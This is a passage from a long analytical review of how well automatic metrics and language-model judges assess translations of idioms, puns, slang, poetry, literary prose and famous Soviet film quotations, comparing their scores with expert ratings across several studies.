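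Gemma 4 scored between 0.72 in Greek and nearly 1.00 in Turkish. The largest MetricX-24 model ranged from 0.36 in Arabic to 0.96 in Russian, so it is much less reliable on the mixtures than its ratios indicate. Marmonier and colleagues conclude that Gemma is better at tracking subtle differences in idiomaticity. But the series varies the number of mistranslated idioms in a segment, so it doesn't test finer differences, such as whether "very rarely" is an adequate translation of "once in a blue moon".

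The ratio and τ sometimes disagree. Qwen 3's ratio of 1.038 in Arabic counts as literality bias, but its τ there is slightly positive (0.06), so it is better described as undecided. In Greek, reasoning raised its ratio from 1.09 to 1.18, which looks like a stronger bias, yet τ improved from −0.75 to −0.37. This is probably because reasoning spread its scores further apart. The ratio depends on the size of the gaps between scores, while τ depends only on their order, so a few very large gaps in favour of the literal version could raise the ratio even as the ordering improves.

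Reasoning often strengthened a model's existing preference. With reasoning, the smallest Gemma's ratio moved further from 1 in both Spanish, where it fell from 0.85 to 0.81, and Greek, where it rose from 2.1 to 3.2. A model that doesn't know a Greek phrase can't work out its meaning by thinking longer, and may only find more reasons to mark it wrong.

### Size or language coverage

Larger models did better within most of the families that Marmonier and colleagues tested. In Greek, MetricX-24's ratio falls from 1.26 at 1.2 billion parameters to 0.85 at 3.7 billion and 0.51 at 13 billion. Qwen's falls from 2.30 at 8 billion to 1.36 at 14 billion and 1.18 at 32 billion. We would expect this if recognising idioms depends largely on memory.

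Size can't be the whole explanation, though. The largest MetricX-23 and the largest MetricX-24 both have 13 billion parameters and share a base model, but their ratios in Italian are 1.72 and 0.77. Marmonier and colleagues think the newer metric benefited from a larger set of MQM ratings, and perhaps also from being trained to work both with and without references. OLMo is a clearer example. The smallest Gemma, built to run on small devices, beat the 32-billion-parameter OLMo on the graded series in every language except Greek. Because OLMo had limited multilingual training, Marmonier and colleagues conclude that size helps only if the training data included the relevant idioms.

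The judges' bias is usually worst in Greek, the least resourced of the nine languages, which suggests that language coverage matters. The other languages don't follow this pattern as neatly. The bias is stronger in Italian than in Turkish for CometKiwi (1.42 against 1.09), the largest MetricX-23 (1.72 against 1.03) and OLMo (1.30 against 1.01), even though there is far more Italian text on the internet.

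Differences between the test sentences may account for part of this, because Marmonier and colleagues didn't use the same idioms in every language. Nearly all the Greek equivalents they print replace one vivid image with another. Not caring less about what someone says becomes writing them on one's old shoes, and putting someone "through the wringer" becomes baking the fish on their lips. Many of the Spanish equivalents are plain. "He got cold feet" becomes *se echó atrás* ("he backed out"), which anyone with basic Spanish can understand. To accept the Greek translations, a judge has to recognise a Greek idiom as well as an English one. Part of the apparent preference for literal Greek may therefore be a failure to recognise Greek idioms.

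The remedy for this bias depends on its cause. An instruction to value natural phrasing might help a judge that favours word-for-word translations, but it wouldn't help one that can't interpret the Greek idiom about old shoes. Adding a third version of each sentence, with a plain paraphrase of the idiom, would distinguish the two cases. If a judge scored the paraphrase above the literal version but the Greek idiom below the literal version, the problem would be its Greek vocabulary. *ACES* contains such paraphrases for German and English, but nobody seems to have used them for this comparison.

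Coverage and size both seem necessary, but we can't tell from the study how much each contributes. It includes only a few models per family, and the smaller Qwen models are distilled, or trained partly on the outputs of larger ones, so they differ in more than size. We also don't know how much Greek or Italian text most of these models were trained on. A cleaner experiment would train models of several sizes on the same text while varying the share of one language.

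### Passing the test without knowing the idiom

A judge can also pass a paired test without recognising the idiom. The literal French version of "I have other fish to fry" sounds odd even to a French reader who speaks no English, so a judge could mark it down just for sounding odd. Similarly, a model could have chosen the more natural English sentence in R'baiti and colleagues' Darija test. For many purposes this is good enough, since the judge still rejects the bad translation. But a judge that relies on how natural a translation sounds would miss one that reads well and means something else, as with the snapped willow in Li Bai's poem.

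A scorer could also do well on the graded series simply by penalising literal translation. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) uses very similar pairs, including the same sentence about fish, to check automatic measures of how literal a translation is. It mixes literal and idiomatic sentences in different proportions, and all but one of the measures fall steadily as the idiomatic share rises.

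Such a habit would cause errors on idioms that do carry over word for word. "Break the ice" is *briser la glace* in French, and a judge that penalised this for being literal would be wrong. Marmonier and colleagues deliberately excluded such idioms, so their results can't distinguish a judge that recognises which idioms carry over from one that penalises all literal translations. Gemma's very low ratios are compatible with either.

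Some of the pairs also lack a clear error. "He ran as fast as he could" is hardly an idiom, and its "literal" French version, *Il a couru aussi vite qu'il le pouvait*, is correct French. The same is true of "She gave up looking for her keys". A judge is right to give both versions of these sentences the same score. Marmonier and colleagues wrote the triplets with the help of dictionaries and native-speaking colleagues but didn't measure whether independent speakers agreed with them. With only 20 French triplets, a few doubtful ones could noticeably affect a ratio close to 1, such as OLMo's 1.07.

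### One question or two

Puns are a harder test because a literal translation can keep every word's meaning and still lose the joke. In *Puns Lost in Translation*, Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps (2026) studied French translations of English puns, with closed models among their judges. One pun is "Old photographers never die, they just lose their focus". A French translator can write that old photographers lose sight of their *objectifs*, a word that means both "lenses" and "goals".

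For each of about 300 puns, the main comparison pairs a professional French translation that keeps the joke with a mostly literal machine translation. Annotators judged 36 per cent of the machine translations successful, since some puns still work when translated literally. Seeing the sun "in a different light", for example, works equally well in French. The data include cases where a literal translation succeeds, which Marmonier and colleagues left out.

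Ermakova and colleagues prompted each model in two ways. One prompt simply asked whether the French was a good translation. The other method put two separate questions, whether the French preserved the meaning and whether it was wordplay, and counted a translation as successful if it did both. These are the percentages of "yes" answers:

| Question | Translations | Annotators | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 |
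|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a good translation? | Professional | 100 | 42 | 35 |
| | Mostly literal | 36 | 27 | 22 |
| Does it preserve the meaning? | Professional | 100 | 37 | 38 |
| | Mostly literal | 67 | 25 | 27 |
| Is it wordplay? | Professional | 100 | 96 | 87 |
| | Mostly literal | 37 | 86 | 74 |

On the overall question, both models rejected most of the professional translations and rated them only somewhat higher than the literal ones. Two small open models did worse. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 accepted 43 per cent of the professional translations and 44 per cent of the literal ones, and Llama 3.1 accepted 3 per cent of each.

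Asking separately about meaning and wordplay, and requiring a "yes" to both, would not have led Gemini to accept more of the professional translations. It judged that 37 per cent of them preserved the meaning, so at most 37 per cent could have passed both questions, compared with the 42 per cent it accepted when asked the overall question. But the separate answers do show where the judgments go wrong. The models recognised wordplay in nearly all the professional translations, but also reported it in most of the literal ones, including many in which the annotators saw none.

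Ermakova and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models find so much wordplay. The models may agree with whatever the prompt implies, or they may see an English pun and treat the French as one too. The second reason can't apply here, because the wordplay prompt contained only the French text. A demonstration with the sentence "I think my learning curve has turned into a circle" supports the first. Gemini explained the pun when asked to, and when asked why the sentence was not a pun, it explained that too. The models may also be responding to the form of the jokes. A sentence about old photographers who never die has the shape of a joke in French even when the punchline no longer has a double meaning.

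The models' answers about meaning are easier to defend. Another French version has old photographers catching *pellicules*, which means both "film" and "dandruff". The pun works, but it arguably doesn't preserve the original meaning, and a careful human might also answer "no" or "partially". The annotators presumably accepted such changes as part of translating a pun, but the prompt didn't tell the models to, so some of the disagreement is about what the question means.

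Asking separate questions can work better on other tasks. *VIVID* (2026) compares four ways of prompting a judge to evaluate answers about Vietnamese idioms. Scoring separate aspects agreed best with human ratings, with a Cohen's κ of 0.79 (a measure similar to Fleiss' κ, but for two raters). Dividing a judgment into parts presumably helps when the model can judge each part, but in the pun study the models were unreliable on the most important part.

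### What a lost pun costs

Ermakova and colleagues also ran GEMBA-MQM, in which a judge lists errors and each critical error deducts 25 points, each major one 5 and each minor one 1. They converted the totals to a scale of 0 to 100, on which each point deducted lowers the score by 4. MQM has no category for lost wordplay, so a judge that follows it has no obvious place to record the loss.

With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the professional translations averaged 57.4 and the mostly literal ones 52.7. That 4.7-point difference equals 1.2 points before conversion, or roughly one extra minor error per sentence. The difference with Gemini was almost the same. A third set of translations, from a system built specifically for puns, averaged 74.9 with GPT-5.1, far above the professional translations, although annotators considered only 77 per cent of them successful. Ermakova and colleagues suspect that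 both judges favour machine-written text. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate such a preference from the effect of other differences in style.

To see how scores respond as jokes disappear, they gradually replaced the professional translations with literal ones, much like the graded series for idioms. The share that annotators considered successful fell from 100 to 36 per cent, but CometKiwi's score barely changed, from 50.4 to 50.3.

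They propose a simple alternative that checks whether a translation contains a word, such as *objectif*, that carried the double meaning in earlier human translations. Across the sets of translations, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the success rates annotators assigned. However, it can only detect solutions that somebody has already found. Only 60 per cent of the professional translations contained a listed word. On newer data, 15 per cent of the best system's translations contained one, although annotators judged 79 per cent of a sample successful. The measure can rank systems, but it would wrongly reject many individual translations, particularly the most original ones.

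### Beyond common English idioms

Marmonier and colleagues used only English source sentences, and most of the idioms appear in any learner's dictionary. They acknowledge that their results may therefore overestimate performance on rarer, more culture-specific idioms. The target languages are all fairly well resourced. The bias is worst in Greek, which still has much more digital text than Darija, so it could be even worse in languages that nobody has tested this way.

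They also tested only models with downloadable weights and used only one style of prompt. A leading closed model would probably do at least as well as Gemma on "once in a blue moon", because the phrase is so common. That guess may not hold for wordplay, since GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did poorly on puns, though stronger models have since replaced both.

Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, provide some evidence from another source language. They had native Chinese speakers assess the idiom in 900 real translations into English by nine systems. The translations contain all sorts of errors, including missing and half-translated idioms. The largest MetricX-24, scoring whole sentences without a reference, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings, and CometKiwi had 0.15. (This is Pearson's r, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship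 and 0 for none.)

MetricX-24 was one of the best systems in Marmonier and colleagues' paired test, but its scores correlated poorly with the ratings from Yang and colleagues' annotators. This is partly because the annotators rated only the idiom, while the metric scored the whole sentence, in which other errors might matter more. In a paired test, the rest of the sentence is nearly the same in both versions, so it has little effect on the difference between their scores. The low correlation means that MetricX-24's scores on real translations are a very poor indicator of whether the idioms are right, but it doesn't prove that the metric can't recognise Chinese idioms.

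When Yang and colleagues gave the metrics only the idiom and its translation, MetricX-24 had a correlation of −0.21 without a reference. Among the 90 idioms that systems had translated too literally, the reference-free metrics had correlations with the severity ratings between −0.08 and −0.12, which are indistinguishable from zero with so few examples. Models that Yang and colleagues trained on annotated examples detected idiom errors better, with an F1 of 0.68, and outperformed a prompted GPT-4o.

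One example from Yang and colleagues shows why a test built on idioms may not work for allusions. A Chinese sentence about oil tycoons attacking the dollar ends with a saying about Xiang Zhuang, who performed a sword dance at a banquet in 206 BC as a pretext for killing the Duke of Pei. The saying describes an action with a hidden target. They list the word-for-word English translation, "Xiang Zhuang's sword dance is aimed at Pei Gong", as having no errors. The literal wording keeps the names, so a reader can look up the story, just as "the willow-breaking song" lets a reader look up Li Bai's tune. A judge that had learned to penalise literal translations would mark both down.

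## Agreement with expert ratings of poetry, slang and literary translation

Paired tests isolate a single idiom, but in real translations a lost idiom is one fault among several. Testing judges on real translations requires expert ratings, and until recently there were few for figurative or culture-bound text. Tian and colleagues found fewer than 1,000 ratings in each earlier collection and built their own, called MENT, with 7,530.

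### Ten translations of each text

MENT contains 753 short texts, 398 in Chinese and 355 in English. They come from social media, culture-specific or idiomatic writing, poetry and literary prose. The Chinese verse consists of Tang dynasty poems and Song dynasty lyrics, and the English verse comes from Project Gutenberg. A language model picked texts that looked hard to translate, and people checked its choices. Ten systems, from the older translation model NLLB to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then translated each text into the other language.

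At least two raters with degrees in translation scored each translation from 0 to 4. A 0 means a severe failure to understand the source, and a 2 means the translation is understandable but literal or skewed. A 3 requires the right meaning, including any slang or idiom, and a 4 also requires natural wording. The penalty for missing an idiom is therefore fixed in advance, and even a fluent translation that misses one should score at most 2.

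Tian and colleagues checked the raters by comparing the scores that each pair gave to the ten translations of a text, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. Raters rescored the 22.2 per cent of texts that fell below this threshold. The researchers discarded the 4.7 per cent of rescored texts that still failed.

They then summarised each automatic scorer's agreement with the raters in a combined score, the average of twelve figures multiplied by 100. Six of the figures measure how well the scorer ranks the ten systems by their average quality, and six measure how well it scores individual translations. The table gives the combined score and the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) for individual translations:

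| Scorer | Combined score | Chinese to English (ρ) | English to Chinese (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23, no reference | 31.9 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| MetricX-24, no reference | 41.7 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| CometKiwi | 42.8 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 68.7 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| COMET, with reference | 69.0 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| GEMBA-DA | 77.2 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| RATE | 80.4 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

GEMBA-DA, which here uses the original GEMBA prompt with GPT-4o as the judge, did far better than the quality-estimation metrics. One of those metrics, CometKiwi, ranked the ten Chinese-to-English systems in an order almost unrelated to the raters' (ρ = 0.06), although its average scores correlated strongly with theirs (Pearson's r = 0.91). Pearson's r is sensitive to outliers, so CometKiwi probably gave low scores to one or two very bad systems but failed to order the rest correctly.

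Tian and colleagues blame the metrics' failure on training data that is mostly literal or formal. They also ran several scorers on a standard English–German dataset, where MetricX-23 had a Pearson correlation of 0.63 with human ratings of individual translations. On MENT's Chinese-to-English translations, the correlation was only 0.15. Figurative language may not be the only cause of the drop, because the language pair changed along with the kind of text.

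GPT-4o agreed less with the raters when asked for a list of errors (GEMBA-MQM) instead of a single score. This fits the researchers' doubts about error lists for this kind of text. But error lists also give many translations the same score, which by itself can reduce a rank correlation.

### A judge that can search the web

Tian and colleagues designed RATE, a judge that combines several prompted models, to handle unfamiliar slang and inconsistent scoring. A core agent, running on GLM-4.6, chooses the next step for up to ten rounds. It can send a question to a search agent, which queries Bing and summarises the results. It can also call an evaluation agent, running on GPT-4o, which returns a score from 0 to 4, a confidence level and a list of expressions that may need looking up. If the confidence is below 0.9, a comparison agent can compare the translation with another that has already been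 scored.

One example from RATE is 夺笋啊, a slang phrase that literally means something like "snatching bamboo shoots". It is a pun on 多损啊 ("how mean"), which sounds almost the same. The core agent searched for the phrase and passed the explanation to the evaluation agent, which gave the translation "I'm not going to take it" a 0. The next version, which offered "So savage", "That's brutal" and "How mean", got a 4. RATE stores what it finds, so it didn't need to search again for that version.

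"How ridiculous!" took longer to score. The evaluation agent gave it a 2 with a confidence of 0.8, and asking again made no difference. The core agent then had the comparison agent compare it with a translation worth 1 point. The comparison agent does this twice, swapping the order, to cancel out any preference for whichever version comes first. It preferred "How ridiculous!", so the score stayed at 2.

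(RATE's final comment on "I'm not going to take it" describes it as a word-for-word translation, although it contains no bamboo shoots. The score was right, but the explanation was not.)

To find out which parts matter, Tian and colleagues removed the search agent, the comparison agent and then both:

| Version | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RATE | 83.3 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
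| Without search | 78.2 | 76.9 | 77.6 |
| Without comparison | 81.7 | 76.3 | 79.0 |
| Without either | 77.6 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| GEMBA-DA | 76.7 | 77.7 | 77.2 |

Without either agent, RATE does slightly worse than GEMBA-DA. This is surprising because the prompt for RATE's evaluation agent still includes the raters' scale, with an explicit warning not to give a 3 if the slang is wrong, while GEMBA-DA's prompt mentions only meaning and grammar. The warning may do little if the model can't interpret the slang. RATE's coarser scale may also have cancelled out some of the benefit, since scores from 0 to 4 produce more ties than scores from 0 to 100.

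RATE's advantage doesn't extend to ordinary text. On the English–German dataset, it ranked translation systems very well, but its correlation for individual translations was only 0.39, compared with 0.48 for CometKiwi. Tian and colleagues call its performance on this dataset comparable to that of existing metrics, but this is true only of the system rankings.

### Whether search helps with allusions

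Without search, RATE loses 5.1 points on translations from Chinese into English but only 0.5 points on those from English into Chinese. Tian and colleagues link the difficulty of judging translations from Chinese to the many historical allusions in Chinese poetry and literature, and say that search supplies the missing background. This is plausible, since a judge could look up an allusion like Li Bai's willow tune. But Tian and colleagues report the results without search only for all four domains combined, so we can't tell which texts benefited from search.

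They do report results by domain for the full version of RATE and for GEMBA-DA. Averaging the six figures for each direction gives the following differences, where a positive number means that RATE agreed better with the raters:

| Domain | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | +7.2 | +4.2 |
| Culture-specific text | +1.7 | +4.6 |
| Poetry | +2.4 | −5.5 |
| Literary prose | +6.0 | −3.3 |

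RATE's advantage is much larger for Chinese social media than for Chinese poetry, the opposite of what we would expect if allusions explained the benefit of search. For individual translations of Chinese poems, RATE's rank correlation with the raters is 0.615, against 0.605 for GEMBA-DA. The gain on Chinese prose fits the explanation better, but those passages come from a collection of metaphors, and a search engine won't usually explain a metaphor that the writer invented.

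New slang explains the pattern at least as well. Tian and colleagues collected the Chinese posts directly from social media but took the English ones from existing datasets, so the Chinese posts may contain more recent expressions. The choice of model also matters. When they used GLM-4.6 for every part of RATE and for GEMBA-DA, RATE led by 4.6 points on translations from Chinese and by 2.4 on translations into Chinese. In the main experiment, which used GPT-4o for scoring, RATE led by 6.6 points from Chinese and trailed by 0.3 into Chinese.

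These comparisons can't rule out the allusion explanation, because RATE and GEMBA-DA differ in more ways than search. GPT-4o's training data may also cover the most famous Tang poems well enough that searching adds little. Running RATE without search on each domain separately would be a much better test and wouldn't require new human ratings.

### Rating only the cultural phrase

MENT's raters scored whole translations, whereas the raters for CulT-Eval, the dataset used in Han and colleagues' *From Words to Worlds*, judged whether a translation correctly expressed one marked cultural phrase. GPT-5 searched Chinese books, subtitles, documentaries and official texts for candidate sentences, and annotators discarded about a third of the roughly 12,000 it found. Idioms, proverbs and similar expressions make up almost a third of the examples.

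COMET, which compares a translation with a reference, had a correlation of 0.45 with these human judgments. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, had 0.30, and MetricX without a reference had 0.25. The judge that Han and colleagues built, which receives an explanation of each phrase, reached 0.68. (The 0.88 quoted earlier for the same judge comes from the translations of a single system.)

Han and colleagues also found that BLEU and COMET scores fell when a translation left out the cultural phrase, but changed little for two other kinds of error, literal renderings and added explanations. One would expect this from metrics that compare overall similarity, because a literal rendering leaves most of the sentence intact.

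Some of the human judgments are debatable. The Chinese phrase 吃软不吃硬 (literally "eats soft, doesn't eat hard") describes someone who responds to kindness but not to pressure. The reference translation renders it as "amenable to coaxing but not coercion". The annotators marked another translation, with the words "better to persuasion than force", as wrong, although it received a high COMET score of 0.83 and many readers would accept it. The preprint also leaves its tables of results for individual systems empty, which is another reason to be cautious about its figures.

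### Poems and Buddhist scripture

The Chinese poems in MENT come from PoetMT, a set of 608 Tang, Song and Yuan poems with English translations by Xu Yuanchong. In *Large Language Models for Classical Chinese Poetry Translation*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) scored translations of these poems on adequacy, fluency and elegance, the three qualities Yan Fu named in 1898. Adequacy means getting the words and the historical and cultural facts right. Fluency covers rhyme, rhythm and form, and elegance covers imagery, emotion and theme.

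GPT-4 rated 100 translated poems from 1 to 5 on sound, form and "beauty of meaning". The average of these scores had a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings, and the score for meaning alone had a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.13 for COMET and −0.23 for BLEU. With the same prompts, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.57, so the result depended heavily on the model.

These are high correlations for poetry, but GPT-4's average leaves out adequacy, the quality that most directly concerns allusions. The prompt for beauty of meaning covers a translation's depth and richness, so the snapped willow in Li Bai's poem could score well for its atmosphere even though it is a mistranslation.

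Chen and colleagues had people assess adequacy separately. Four native English speakers compared 758 translated sentences with references and marked each one adequate or inadequate. Their method can't register an allusion that the reference itself leaves out. (The human ratings of meaning also contain an oddity. One system's average is 0.8, although the lowest possible score is 1.)

When they examined 50 translations more closely, they considered 22 to be failures and attributed seven of those to missing cultural context. One comes from a famous line about "the moon of Qin times, the passes of Han times", in which the poet names two dynasties to suggest that the frontier wars have lasted for centuries. The translation, "The moon still shines on mountain passes as of yore", omits the dynasties but keeps the sense of long duration, and some translators would probably defend it.

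*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* tests judges on Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Pali has far less digital text than Chinese. The study's author, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 English translations by DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3. He found 310 valid, 99 with minor errors and 91 with major ones.

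GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the same translations by majority vote, with a published English translation as an aid. Their labels matched the author's on 72.4 per cent of the translations (Cohen's κ = 0.56). The models missed only five of the 190 translations in which he found an error, but they reported errors in 102 of the 310 he considered valid. A translator who departs from the usual wording would often have valid choices marked as errors.

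The same three models also scored the translations with a GEMBA prompt and no reference translation. In a randomly chosen pair of translations, one with a major error and one without, the one with the error had a 92 per cent chance of getting the worse average score. With a panel of models closer in ability to the translators, the chance was 79 per cent. CometKiwi was close to random guessing.

Reviewing only the worst-scoring tenth of the 500 translations would find 47 per cent of the major errors, compared with 82 per cent in a larger sample of 3,000. Much of this gap arises because the smaller set contains 91 major errors but a tenth of it is only 50 translations, so even a perfect judge could have found no more than 55 per cent of the errors. The author, however, attributes the gap to the labels, because models had labelled the larger sample.

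This is encouraging evidence that strong judges can find serious errors in a low-resource language, though Pali may be an unusually easy case. The published translation is freely available online, so the models may have seen it in training. The study also provides little evidence about allusions, since a major error could be anything from an omitted phrase to a mistranslated doctrinal term. Rare vocabulary didn't seem to make the judges less accurate, but the author measured that against labels from the same three models. If all three had missed the same reference, their labels and scores would both have marked the translation as correct.

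### Good solutions marked as errors

Literary translators often have to depart from the source to make a passage work. Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026), in *Creativity Bias*, tested whether a judge can distinguish such departures from mistakes. They chose six texts of up to 182 words: a poem, a short story and a thriller in each of English and Russian. The English texts were translated into Dutch and Catalan, and the Russian ones into Dutch. Each text had three translations into each target language, one by a human, one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-4o with a professional's corrections, for a total of 27.

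Experienced literary translators marked errors and gave "Kudos" to especially good solutions. Three doctoral students who were also translators examined places in the source that call for creativity, such as metaphors and idioms. For each one, they recorded whether the translation reproduced the original or made a creative shift. Gerrits and colleagues combined these annotations in a creativity index:

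index = 100 × (creative shifts / places that call for creativity − (error points − Kudos) / source words)

If a 150-word text has 20 such places, a translation with 8 creative shifts, 10 error points and 1 Kudos scores 100 × (8/20 − 9/150) = 34.

GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, then marked errors in the same translations. Adding up the counts for each type gives:

| Translation | Errors marked by professionals | Errors marked by GPT-5.2 |
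|---|---|---|
| Human | 49 | 104 |
| Machine, corrected by a professional | 80 | 110 |
| Machine | 157 | 109 |

The professionals found over three times as many errors in the machine translations as in the human ones, whereas GPT-5.2 found about the same number in both. The professionals had marked only 28.3 per cent of the errors that GPT-5.2 marked. It also marked 15 of the 38 Kudos as errors, seven of them as major.

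Some of GPT-5.2's mistakes involved culture-specific items. An American "second floor" is one flight up, which in Dutch is the *eerste verdieping* ("first floor"). GPT-5.2 marked this as an error in the human translation but accepted *tweede verdieping* ("second floor") in the machine translation, which is one storey too high. It also objected when translators converted feet to metres. It more likely compared the wording too closely with the source than lacked the relevant knowledge, since it could surely explain how Europeans number floors.

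When Gerrits and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the list of places that call for creativity, its classifications matched the students' for 63.6 per cent of them. It found 55 creative shifts in the human translations and 54 in the machine translations, while the students found only 35 in the machine translations. The creativity index based on its annotations had a rank correlation of 0.16 with the one based on human annotations, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 27 translations.

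Gerrits and colleagues describe this as a bias in favour of machine translation. The judge does rate machine translation more favourably than the professionals do, but it found nearly equal numbers of errors in all three types, which suggests that it can't tell them apart rather than that it prefers one. The professionals who marked the errors had also produced the human translations, so they may have been biased in favour of those. The sample is so small that a few short texts or one strict annotator could noticeably change the results.

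Other studies have found similar results. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers compared 386 pairs of passages from human and machine translations of books, with two readers for each pair. They preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons, but automatic metrics and language-model judges favoured the machine versions. These preferences are an imperfect standard too, because readers tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. Ermakova and colleagues also found that their judges scored some machine translations of puns above professional ones, but they note that the wider evidence on whether judges favour AI-written text is mixed.

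A similar problem may affect quality-estimation metrics. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (Griebel and Underwood, 2026) analysed 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels. The more a paragraph's grammar resembled that of books originally written in English, the lower its CometKiwi score tended to be. Griebel and Underwood interpret this as a possible trade-off between fluency and faithfulness. It could also mean that CometKiwi gives lower scores to translations that take liberties in order to read naturally. The two explanations are hard to separate without human ratings of faithfulness.

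### When the experts disagree

In MENT, 22.2 per cent of the texts were re-rated, which shows how often trained raters differ even with a scale designed for the purpose. Raters still disagree in the final ratings, despite the checks. One English sentence says that "Shetlands", meaning the ponies, take part in a race called the Shetland Pony Grand National. A Chinese translation took the word to mean the Shetland Islands and said that the race is held there. Four raters gave the translation 0 (a severe failure), 1, 2 and 3 (entirely correct meaning), so a judge that gave any of these scores would agree with one of the experts.

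Such differences could pass the check because a correlation doesn't depend on how strict the raters are. If one rater gives three translations 4, 3 and 2 and another gives them 2, 1 and 0, their scores correlate perfectly. Tian and colleagues also report correlations above 0.9 between raters, but they calculated these from each system's total score across all the texts that two raters shared. Disagreements about individual sentences largely cancel out in such totals. Tian and colleagues may also have removed some of the most interesting allusions by discarding the texts on which raters never agreed.

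Raters' expertise matters too. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2024) compares student and professional raters on a collection of more than 2,000 literary translations. Students using MQM failed to recognise nearly 60 per cent of the human translations as better than the machine ones. A model judge that agreed closely with those students would make many of the same mistakes.

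Disagreement also limits how high a judge's correlation can go. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) gives 0.48 as a typical correlation between two raters who use a common method of scoring translations. Suppose that each rater's score is the true quality plus independent random noise. A judge that knew the true quality would then have a correlation of √0.48 = 0.69 with one rater. With the average of two raters, it would have

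√(2 × 0.48 / (1 + 0.48)) = 0.81

A third rater no better than the other two would have a correlation of 0.56 with their average, so a judge can exceed the correlation of 0.48 between the two raters without being better than a typical rater.

This calculation treats disagreement as noise, which averaging reduces. But raters may disagree about an allusion because only one of them recognises it. If three raters give the translation of the snapped willow a 4 and the fourth, who knows the tune, gives it a 1, the average is 3.25. A judge that also recognised the tune and gave the translation a 1 would have a lower agreement score, even though its rating was right. In such cases, it would be better to ask the fourth rater to explain the score and see whether the others change their minds.

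### How a high correlation can hide missed allusions

Correlations can hide a blind spot just as pairwise accuracy can, even with perfect raters. Imagine a judge that scores everything else exactly as the experts do but never notices a lost allusion. Let σ be the standard deviation of its scores, which reflects all the other differences in quality. The experts deduct a further *d* points for each lost allusion, and a proportion *p* of the translations have one. If lost allusions are unrelated to the other faults, they add *d*²*p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the experts' scores, and the correlation between judge and experts is

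r = σ / √(σ² + *d*²*p*(1 − *p*))

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 4, σ is 1.2, a lost allusion lowers the rating by 2 points, and 5 per cent of translations lose one. The correlation is then 1.2 / √(1.44 + 0.19) = 0.94. If half of the translations lose an allusion, it is still 0.77. GEMBA-DA's corresponding correlations on MENT were 0.70 from Chinese and 0.68 into Chinese, so a judge that never noticed a lost allusion could have achieved a higher correlation.

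Rankings of whole systems can hide even more of what a judge misses. If all ten systems lose allusions equally often, the experts deduct about the same amount from each system's average, and the order stays the same. A judge that notices none of the lost allusions could then still rank the systems perfectly. Half of the combined score in MENT comes from such rankings.

Reporting a separate correlation for texts with allusions would help, but it could still be fairly high, as the figure of 0.77 shows. It would be more direct to have experts mark which translations keep the allusion, then compare the judge's average scores for those that keep it and those that lose it. In the example, the judge's average would be the same for both groups, while the experts' averages would differ by 2 points.

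## Famous film quotations: what judges miss in a whole work

A judge can agree well with experts about a whole work and still miss the few lines its audience cares about most. To test for this, researchers need to know which lines those are, preferably from a source other than their own judgment. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) used audience polls about five Soviet film comedies.

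Russian speakers often quote old films. In the essay *Ностальгия по повседневности*, Trukhanova mentions a 2001 dictionary that lists 15,000 film quotations. Someone uneasy about a business deal might say "vague doubts torment me", an absurdly grand line from a 1973 comedy, and expect everyone to recognise it. Subtitles don't mark such lines as famous, and many are short and plain.

### Choosing and explaining the lines

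Some years before the study, a blogger unconnected with it asked readers to name their favourite quotations from each film, without giving them a list. Between 264 and 530 people answered for each film. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept the quotations whose share of the votes passed a cut-off of 2 to 5 per cent, depending on the film. That left 71 quotations: 23 from *The Diamond Arm*, 18 from *Gentlemen of Fortune*, 11 each from *Ivan Vasilievich Changes Profession* and *The Pokrov Gates*, and 8 from *Carnival Night*. They take up 130 of the films' 5,110 subtitle entries, or about 2.5 per cent.

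A language model then drafted an explanation of why each quotation is funny or hard to translate, and suggested possible translations. Zamaraeva, a native Russian speaker who has worked as a translator, corrected the drafts until she could approve one analysis and one English reference translation for each quotation. This took less than a working day per film.

One analysis concerns a banquet in *Ivan Vasilievich*. The tsar's table is piled with black and red caviar, while a cheap Soviet vegetable spread, which Russians call "eggplant caviar", appears as a rare delicacy from overseas. The analysis includes a warning not to call the spread caviar in translation, because English-speaking viewers would think it was real caviar. Without the warning, GPT-5.2 called it caviar in all 48 of its translations, and the newer GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also did so every time. With the warning, GPT-5.2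 still did so in 11 of 14 translations, but the newer models never did.

### Six amounts of help

Each model translated the complete subtitles under six conditions, which differed in how much help the prompt gave. Zamaraeva scored one translation per condition for each of the two newer models, looking only at the quotations and not knowing which model or condition had produced them. A major error counts as 1 and a minor error as a fifth of that:

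score = (major errors + minor errors / 5) / number of quotations

On *Carnival Night*, with its eight quotations, one major and one minor error give 1.2/8 = 0.15. The table shows her scores for GPT-6 Sol on two of the films, where lower is better. The last column gives the average scores from a language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which also assessed only the quotations:

| What the translator receives | *Ivan Vasilievich*, human | *Carnival Night*, human | *Carnival Night*, judge |
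|---|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Descriptions of the characters | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
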